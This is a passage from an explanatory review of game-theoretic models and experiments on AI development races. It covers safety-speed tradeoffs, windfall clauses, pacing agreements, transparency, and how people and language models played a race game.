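But safe play can die out even when it is better for everyone. An unsafe player takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. A safe player takes half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Over one race against each kind of rival, the unsafe player therefore wins three times as much, before counting its speed and risk. Safe play spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

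If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent:

| Setback risk, *p* | Better for the players as a group | What spreads without regulation | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play | Needlessly slows development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Unsafe play | Makes the players better off |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play | Changes little |

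With five players in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a race with more players is more likely to have an unsafe winner. The lower threshold stays the same, so more competitors widen the range of risks in which regulation helps.

In a long race, the benefits along the way matter more than the distant prize, and regulation can serve to encourage risk-taking. In Han and colleagues' main example, the benefit per round is 4 and safety costs 1. If nobody checks for unsafe play, the players as a group earn more by playing unsafely until the risk of a setback reaches 50 percent. But players who copy their rival's last move can already hold off unsafe players once the risk passes 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the players are more cautious than is good for them, so this is the range where a regulator should encourage risk.

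"Good for them" is the important qualification. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the players, so customers and bystanders don't count. They do extend the model to setbacks that also hurt an unsafe player's rivals. In a short race this changes neither threshold, because a safe player facing an unsafe rival earns almost nothing anyway and so has little to lose. If a setback harmed millions of people outside the race, safe play would be better for society at risks well below 33 percent. The finding that regulation needlessly slows development is therefore much more convincing for a failed product than for a disaster. (In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people play a laboratory version of the game.)

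### Unequal competitors

Han's players all have the same number of rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put them in networks where a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few, much as some companies sell in dozens of markets and others in one. In short races, this inequality made unsafe play less common across a wide range of risks. In long races, it almost removed the need to encourage risk-taking, although it sometimes helped unsafe play spread where safe play would have been better.

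When Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of the best-connected players always play SAFE, many others followed. In long races, fixing the behavior of the single best-connected player, one player out of a thousand, was usually enough to get the whole population to play SAFE. The team concludes that a regulator could concentrate on a few prominent developers. But in a long race with little risk, the same policy suppresses useful innovation.

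This depends on comparing players by their total earnings. A well-connected player competes in more races and so earns more in total, and others copy it because it looks successful. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of rivals, the networks behaved almost like a population of equally connected players. The result is also hard to apply to the handful of companies that train frontier models, because it comes from a model of a thousand firms copying their neighbours.

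In Armstrong's model, a larger capability gap lets the leader be safer, so a race with one dominant team is less dangerous than a close one. But the gap reduces the danger only if the leader uses it for safety, and a leader that overestimates its rivals will act as though the gap were small.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong's model, each new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and splits them among more firms. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. With more rivals, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. In an invented example, a single firm with 100 engineers might assign 40 to safety, while four firms with 25 engineers each might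 assign only 5 apiece, or 20 in total. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm values a safe win at 10, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −20, and AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it. The firm expects −2 if it builds AGI first and −8 if a rival does. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it 0, but it can't ensure that alone. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology, ask for regulation and keep investing in it. The model doesn't show that the warnings are sincere,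 since a company might also want regulation that burdens its competitors.

The critical number also affects whether AI is overfunded. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra money can also make AGI safer because they spend some of it on safety, but if there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger if only a few firms were racing. Their suggestions include fewer competitors with more support for each, and a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed.

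Models disagree about whether more competitors always add danger. Polborn (2025) studied a contest in which a second competitor creates the danger but further competitors reduce recklessness. This can happen if each new rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, and so lowers the reward for taking risks. Armstrong's model gives a similar result when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

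Gan finds that each developer races harder as others join, provided the newcomers don't change the industry's total danger at a given level of research effort. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers may put less of their compute into research, though the overall risk still rises in Gan's examples. So the case for fewer competitors is fairly good when they are close together in the race and can see each other's progress, but it doesn't hold for every race.

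### Making the prize smaller

Another way to make a race safer is to reduce the prize for winning. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which AI developers promise in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. They mainly wanted to share the benefits of AI more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added the clause to Armstrong's model and found that it could also make the race safer.

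The winner and the losers value the donated money equally, so they have no reason to fight over it. Only the part that the winner keeps is worth racing for, and this has the same effect as lower enmity. If the firms pledge a share *τ* of the prize, and regard a donation as a fraction *d* as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from *e* to

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

In the earlier example, a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 gave a 60 percent chance of disaster. If *d* is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the firms, and pledging 65 percent of the prize lowers enmity to about 0.2. That equals the gap, so the leader can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87, even though it gives away most of the prize, because without the pledge it would probably have caused a disaster and received nothing. The runner-up's expected payoff also rises, from 0.20 to about 0.70.

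The firms may also sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In an example with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 2, Bova and colleagues find that both would pledge the entire prize if a donated dollar was worth at least about 60 cents to them. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, since they have more to gain from making it safe. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, to prevent some firms from waiting for others to sign.

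The harder problem is making the winner pay. Bova and colleagues show that firms would usually rather keep the clause than abandon it after learning how capable their rivals are. But a leader with a gap larger than the enmity would have been completely safe without the clause, so for that leader it is only a cost. Once the race is over, every winner is similarly tempted to keep the money, because doing so no longer makes anything less safe. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that a company that owned the most powerful technology in the world might also be able to obstruct the courts.

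A windfall clause works only to the extent that the prize drives the race. Gan tries to separate the prize from the other main cause of racing, that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative case with three developers and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest for the prize before the other cause eliminates over 90 percent of the extra risk from racing. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, it eliminates 69 percent. Averaged over both orders of removal, the shares fall to 65 and 44 percent. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half their compute into research, and the results depend on that assumption. Even so, a smaller prize would help in every case. A clause about profits would do much less in a race between states, because a military advantage can't be given away as profits can.

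### What happens when the assumptions change

The idea of a single winner is the easiest to question. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a quarter, and the lead passes back and forth between companies. This looks more like Han's long race, in which players earn money along the way, than a sprint for one prize. Armstrong's model can partly account for this if enmity is set low, since a company that does well in second place has less reason to mind losing. But AI that builds better AI could give its first owner a lasting advantage, and developers may already be racing for that as though there will be only one winner.

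*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the idea of a single winner to its extreme. Two rivals compete for AGI, and the first to get it dominates the other militarily, politically and economically. A catastrophe would hit both rivals whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect either one's choice between racing and waiting, and each races for fear of coming second. This argument works if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever either rival does. In Armstrong's model, however, a team that wins with more precautions lowers the risk for everyone, including itself. The argument for racing regardless weakens the more a state's own caution can reduce the danger.

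Armstrong's teams also make only one decision. Real developers can watch each other, retaliate and change course, and firms that can do this may be able to sustain a slower pace, as they can in the model by Fudenberg and Koh. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI that might be unsafe. The advantage of being first can lead them to release it too early, especially when their systems use similar technology. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself, and too few firms then enter the market to maximise their joint profits. Waiting in this way makes sense when firms can study the failures of a rival's faulty product, but not when the failure would be a disaster that strikes them too.

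The most important assumption is that safety slows development. Armstrong's formula subtracts one point from a team's score for each point of safety. If it subtracted only half a point, the runner-up would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader could keep a safety level of 2Δ/*e* instead of Δ/*e*. With the gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 percent. If safety didn't slow development at all, teams would have no reason to cut it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring approaches to AI in which taking risks brings little advantage, although they think the technology largely determines how far this is possible.

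How much safety slows a developer down may also depend on how long the race lasts. Testing delays a release by weeks, but an accident might stop a developer for months while it finds the cause and regains its customers' trust. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. In it, UNSAFE players always move faster until they finish or lose everything. A developer would have good reason to consider the delay from an accident if it expected to race for another ten years, but perhaps not if it expected to win by next spring.

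## Models of when rivals would slow down together

Several models newer than Armstrong's address when competitors would choose "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Their results range from companies that restrain themselves for profit to a race that no danger can stop.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster threatens once the leading firm's capability, which grows at up to speed 1, passes a safety threshold that rises at speed *g*. Either firm can change its speed at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, the first firm earns profits at the rate

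exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂),

where *A*₁ is its own capability and *A*₂ is its rival's. The number *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

Suppose *α* is 0.30 and *β* is 0.20. If one firm races for a year while its rival stands still, its profits rise by 35 percent and its rival's fall by 18 percent. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β*, or 0.10 a year. If *g* is 0.5 and both stay exactly at the safety threshold, they advance at half speed and their profits grow at 0.05 a year.

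Racing therefore adds 0.05 a year to the growth of profits, but it exposes the firms to a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs if it has not occurred yet. Let *λ* be a constant hazard above the threshold and *r* the rate at which the firms discount future profits. As a multiple of current annual profits, pacing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)),

and racing forever is worth

1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

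Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In this example, the hazard has to be at least 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or about a 5 percent chance of disaster each year. If the hazard grows as capability moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

Below this level, an agreement to slow down can't last, because a firm that races always does at least as well as it would if both raced. The leading capability rises at full speed whether one firm races or both do, so the danger is the same, and the racing firm earns higher profits if its rival is slower.

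Above this level, pacing can last, but the firms may still end up racing. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 a year in this example. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone doesn't get that benefit, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger is greater.

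| Effective hazard per year | Better for both firms | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing |

In the middle row, the firms face a coordination game. If the hazard is 0.10 and the discount rate is 0.15, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits and racing is worth 6.7, yet each firm will race if it expects the other to. The firms can avoid this if each keeps pacing as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other stops. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. In the bottom row, a firm with a small lead would rather stay at the threshold until its rival catches up, even if it knows the rival will never slow down.

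### Slowing down late

These results assume that the firms start at the safety threshold. If they start above it, with a hazard of 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, two firms that are level in the race would rather pause than keep racing only if safety would catch up within about 3.2 years. The gap grows as fast during a race as it shrinks during a pause, so after racing above the threshold for about 3.2 years, both firms would reject a pause they would have accepted earlier. In this model, a company that thinks safety research is decades behind has little financial reason to pause.

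The pacing equilibrium also requires the leader to give up its lead. The follower races until it catches up, while the leader eventually slows down or stops to let it. A developer whose valuation depends on staying near the front would find this hard to accept.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the other from 0.15 to 0.06, so firms facing a hazard of 0.10 would no longer race. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

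The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to the public. Other simplifications make pacing look easier than it probably is, because the model has only two firms and they agree on how dangerous racing is. A firm that believed the hazard was 0.03 would race in this example, even if its rival believed the hazard was 0.10 and wanted to pace.

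### How hidden progress undermines restraint

Fudenberg and Koh also work out how long progress can stay hidden before pacing breaks down. In their model, a firm's progress earns money, creates danger and becomes visible only when it is deployed, a fixed time after development. If one firm secretly races, its rival starts racing once it notices but can't catch up, because both are then moving at full speed. With a delay of one year and *g* at 0.5, the cheating firm gains a permanent lead equal to half a year of racing.

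The effect of the delay depends on the hazard. With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 0.10, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 5.8 years. At a hazard of 0.06, just above the minimum for pacing, they can sustain it only with a delay of up to about a year. Below the minimum, they race even if they can see everything. If the effective hazard is above the higher cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any delay. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research.

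### How much faster three developers race

Gan uses a different model to estimate how much competition speeds up development. He compares a race to development under a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor equally. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout this period, each developer divides its compute in fixed shares among capability research, safety research and customers, with 5 percent going to safety research.

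Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most capable systems arrive, but it also means spending more months with systems that are already dangerous. In Gan's main example, the first effect is larger. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow development.

Gan asks how much a month of delay has to reduce the total hazard over the takeoff period for developers to accept it. Under a common rule, the answer is 0.0025, because the developers discount the future by 0.25 percent a month. For each of *N* developers in a race, it is

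*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three developers, the first term is 0.0075, since each counts only its own third of the harm that its extra speed would do to the industry. The contest for the prize adds 0.075. A racing developer therefore accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 0.083, or 33 times as much as under a common rule.

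| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If the common rule also required developers to spend 25 percent of compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. The common rule is the one that best serves the developers, so it doesn't account for losses to everyone else. The rule almost stops research, yet the takeoff still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. By the end, each developer has about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start. If chip production grew more slowly, such a small share of compute spent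 on research would take much longer to produce the same capability.

The contest and the uncounted harm to other developers reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private benefit of speed, including the prize. The order in which Gan removes the two causes therefore matters. If developers already counted all the harm from their own research, the race would carry a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, and removing the contest would close only 39 percent of the gap in risk between the original race and the common rule, rather than over 90 percent.

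### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from one of its scenarios. Gan assumes a research share of 50 percent and sets the strength of the contest to fit it. His model therefore estimates how strongly the prize must attract developers if they race, but doesn't predict that they will race.

When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race to 25 percent in the model, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest after the uncounted harm has been removed closes only 20 percent of the gap between those two figures. Averaged over both orders of removal, the uncounted harm becomes a larger cause of the gap than the contest.

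The explanation fails at still lower risks. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, using half the compute is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest, because discounting and the uncounted harm already lead developers to use more. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys didn't cover a takeoff at full speed, which would probably be more dangerous, but someone who accepted such a low figure could not use this version of the model to blame the contest. The explanation also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

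### Why pledges and audits do little in this model

If one developer alone adopts the research share that the common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three developers would not last, since each could gain by speeding up again.

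Gan applies this model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so in the model it leaves the reward for racing unchanged. Audits could still lower the risk by making developers do more safety work, but developers would respond by going faster, which would cancel part of the gain. If each had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing developers would raise the share going to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent.

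In that example, the developers would have no compute left for customers. They lose nothing by this, because the model includes no income from customers during the takeoff. A real company that owed Broadcom or Google billions of dollars next year could not stop serving customers, so Gan probably overstates how far developers would speed up in response to more safety work. His broader point about the Accord doesn't depend on that number, because an audit of safety measures can't by itself stop a developer from moving faster.

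Gan's pessimism about voluntary pledges is less well supported because developers in his model choose one research share for the whole race and can't change it when a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating, and the threat of retaliation keeps them to a slower pace. Gan acknowledges that letting developers respond during the race could change his results. Real developers can respond, although a threat is harder to use against one cheat when there are five companies than when there are two.

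The models also differ on how better safety research affects restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, and they give up less by doing so when safety research is faster. In Gan's model, there is always some danger. When safety research becomes more productive, racing developers gain less from another month of delay, so they speed up and lose between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk that the research would otherwise bring. Whether better safety research encourages restraint may depend on whether it can make a given level of capability safe or only less dangerous.

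### When fear of catastrophe makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers the final decision to deploy AGI. Suppose that the first AGI is safe with probability *π* and would be worth *V* to its owner. Deploying it costs *I*, and a catastrophe would cost each rival *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

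follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*.

For example, let *π* be 0.8, *V* be 20, *I* be 8 and *D* be 100. The leader expects −12 and the follower expects −20, so each rival would rather lead, even though deployment makes both worse off. The paper calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from a *V* of 10, above which leading is better than following, to a *V* of 35, above which the leader expects a gain. If *D* rises to 1,000, the bottom of the range stays at 10 and the top rises to 260. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't discourage either rival from deploying, but it widens the range in which deployment makes both worse off.

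However, this calculation leaves out the case in which neither rival deploys. Both would then get 0, which is better than −12 or −20. If each expected the other to wait, each would want to wait as well, and the game would again be a coordination game. The paper studies a race already under way, in which each side assumes its rival will accelerate. Under that assumption, fear of catastrophe has no effect. The model doesn't show that rivals have to assume this, and agreements and inspections are meant to change that assumption.

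The calculation also changes if a rival believes its own AGI would be safer. Suppose it thinks its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the other side's has a 70 percent chance. Deploying first then avoids an expected loss of 10 from the less safe system, which is more than the cost of 8, so it would want to deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. A larger catastrophe makes this motive stronger. A limited disaster that made everyone more afraid might therefore speed up the race, if each side concluded that only it could be trusted.

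The paper's remedies change the payoffs directly. A developer could deposit money in advance and lose it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer consider the harm to both rivals, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, which, according to the paper, nobody could pay if *D* were the harm from global ruin. Smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployment. Alternatively, the rivals could share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 42 percent of the value of a safe AGI for the rivals to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

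### When a state would pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state's own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and losing control of the AI is a loss of *C*. The chance of losing control is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure the researchers base on surveys of experts. It is zero if the winner paused, because the model defines a pause as a temporary halt that makes superintelligence completely safe. The model therefore gives pausing a larger benefit than any real moratorium could guarantee.

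Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by how much depends on *σ*, which represents uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is low, a small advantage nearly decides the race. For two equally capable states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
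| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless. A government that thought losing control would mean human extinction could easily rate the harm that high, while one that expected a bad but temporary crisis might not.

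In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone can deter a state from racing, because a state that pauses lowers the danger if it wins, and its rival might pause too. The "suicide region" includes the same kind of catastrophe, but it doesn't deter either rival because neither can reduce the danger by stepping aside and the other always goes ahead.

The laggard is less willing to pause than the leader. Suppose the winner takes all, *σ* is 0.2 and one state would have a 73 percent chance of winning if both chose the same policy. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds 0.7, because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard won't join it until *C* exceeds 1.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

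*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives less reason to worry about weak laggards. It models states that can wait to learn how to reduce a technology's risks before deploying it. In the model, a laggard uses the risky technology before catching up with the leader only if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable.

The leader may also be able to persuade the laggard to hold back by sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and receives the leader's other discoveries in return. Both sides can sometimes gain enough from this deal to keep it going without outside enforcement. But when technological leadership is very valuable, they can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

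Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite public letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and the 2023 US order on AI. This is good evidence that experts and voters are concerned, but weaker evidence about what governments will do, since the United States later dropped the order. The work has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

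### Why transparency helps in some races and hurts in others

In Armstrong's model, publishing every team's capability usually makes a race more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, revealing progress can make it safer. Part of the difference comes from luck, which Armstrong's model leaves out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, include luck and find that making capabilities public is safer than letting each state know only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Openness can also correct a state's overestimate of its rival, which may otherwise lead it to neglect safety for no reason.

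| Model | What rivals learn | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each other's capability, before a single choice | Usually raises it |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Each other's capability, when luck also matters | Lowers it unless small leads are decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Each other's internal progress, throughout the race | Can lower it by making pacing easier |
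| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | How close each rival is to deploying AGI | Lowers it early, may raise it at the end |
| Gan | The research findings themselves | Lowers it to the level of a common rule |

The difference also comes from what rivals can do with the information. In a race with a single decision, a team can use it only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. In a longer race, a firm can also use it to catch a cheating rival and respond, which discourages rivals from cheating in the first place. Sharing the findings themselves goes further, because a rival that receives them immediately is no longer behind.

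A long race can come down to a single decision near its end. Inspectors may reassure both sides for years by confirming that neither is close to AGI. But if they then report that one side is about to deploy it, the other may release an unsafe system first because it expects no later chance to recover. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such ending because firms can keep competing as long as they avoid disaster. Their case for transparency is therefore stronger for companies that expect to sell AI for decades than for states that expect the first superintelligence to decide the winner permanently.

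An evaluator might be able to confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how close it was to its rivals. This could deter cheating while giving close competitors less reason to cut back on safety. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that uncertainty about the size of the gap would make states more willing to accept a moratorium, though they have not modelled this effect. But competitors could still estimate each other's positions from the products they release.

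## Experiments with people and AI models playing a race

Real people may not behave like the competitors in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play a version of a race that Han had earlier modelled with other colleagues. Both of their main preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict how they played. The claim in the title comes from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards.

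### The rules and a short race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They put the players in pairs and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company 1 step forward, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. What a player earned in a round depended on both choices:

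| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

These amounts are in experimental units worth 2 pence each. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or £2, and players who were level split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. This risk was private, because a setback didn't reduce the rival's earnings. The loser kept the earnings from each round and couldn't suffer a setback.

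Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the race ends after five rounds. Player A plays Unsafe once and then Safe four times, while Player B always plays Safe. A finishes half a step ahead and has 6.4 units from the rounds plus the prize of 100. Because A played Unsafe in one of the five rounds, the risk of a setback is 12 percent and A's expected payoff is 93.6. B gets 4.6. If A had also played Safe in every round, each player would have received 55.

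Now suppose B responds to A's first move by playing Unsafe in the second round, and both then play Safe. They finish level, and each has 6 units from the rounds, half the prize and a 12 percent risk of losing everything, so each expects 49.3. B does much better by copying A than by falling behind, but both expect less than if neither had played Unsafe. If both had played Unsafe in every round, each would have expected only 24.

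### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses in May 2024, publishing them before collecting any data, which makes it harder for researchers to change their question to suit the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent. But from the second round onward, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90. A winner who played Unsafe that often would have faced a setback risk of about 33 percent in the first group and 51 percent in the second. The researchers' evolutionary model, in the version where players reliably imitate whoever earns more, predicted that Unsafe play would almost disappear above a maximum of about 60 percent.

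The researchers also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect how they played. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. The choice did not predict Unsafe play, even though the gambles and the race involved similar sums of money.

After seeing the early results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference from the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of the players in this group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other. So the experiment provides little evidence that a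 higher private risk makes people more careful, though a larger study might find a modest effect.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

The researchers then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They used a regression, which estimates how each factor is related to a choice when the other factors stay the same. In the fullest version, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round was 0.607. Its p-value was 0.002, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance 0.2 percent of the time if none existed. If a player who had just played Safe had a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, this coefficient implies a 65 percent chance after a rival's Unsafe move.

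The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. If the regression leaves out the player's first move of the game, the coefficient falls to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). The relationship also depends on what happened in the previous round. For a player who would have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when level, the full regression implies these chances when one step behind:

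| Previous round | Chance of playing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | 45% |

Falling behind is therefore associated with more risk-taking only among players who had just played Safe. In a simpler regression where position has the same effect in every situation, players who are ahead are, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind could still make players take more risks. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so those who are behind tend to be more cautious, which could hide any extra risk they take because they are losing.

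Exploratory results carry less weight because researchers can examine many possible relationships and notice the ones that stand out. If they tested 20 factors that had no real effect, on average one would still have a p-value below 0.05. The result for position could easily be due to chance. The result for copying is harder to dismiss, because its p-value is much lower and people also tend to reciprocate in other repeated games. But in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, the coefficient for copying falls to 0.282 and just misses significance (p = 0.057). That regression allows for each pair having its own general tendency to play Unsafe. This may hide some of the copying, because two players who keep copying each other both end up playing Unsafe often.

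The regressions also cannot prove that one player's move caused the other's, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. A follow-up study could test this by pairing people with a computer that plays Unsafe in randomly chosen rounds.

A more basic limitation is that every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less safe. People playing alone for similar rewards might have taken the same risks. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group of people trying to reach a target alone.

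### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models play the two-player race. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check of their experiment. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each of the three risk levels. The researchers compared how often the models and the earlier human players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. They also trained a program to predict each group's later choices and measured how much its predictions relied on the rival's previous move.

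| Player | Unsafe in first five rounds | Weight of rival's previous move in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
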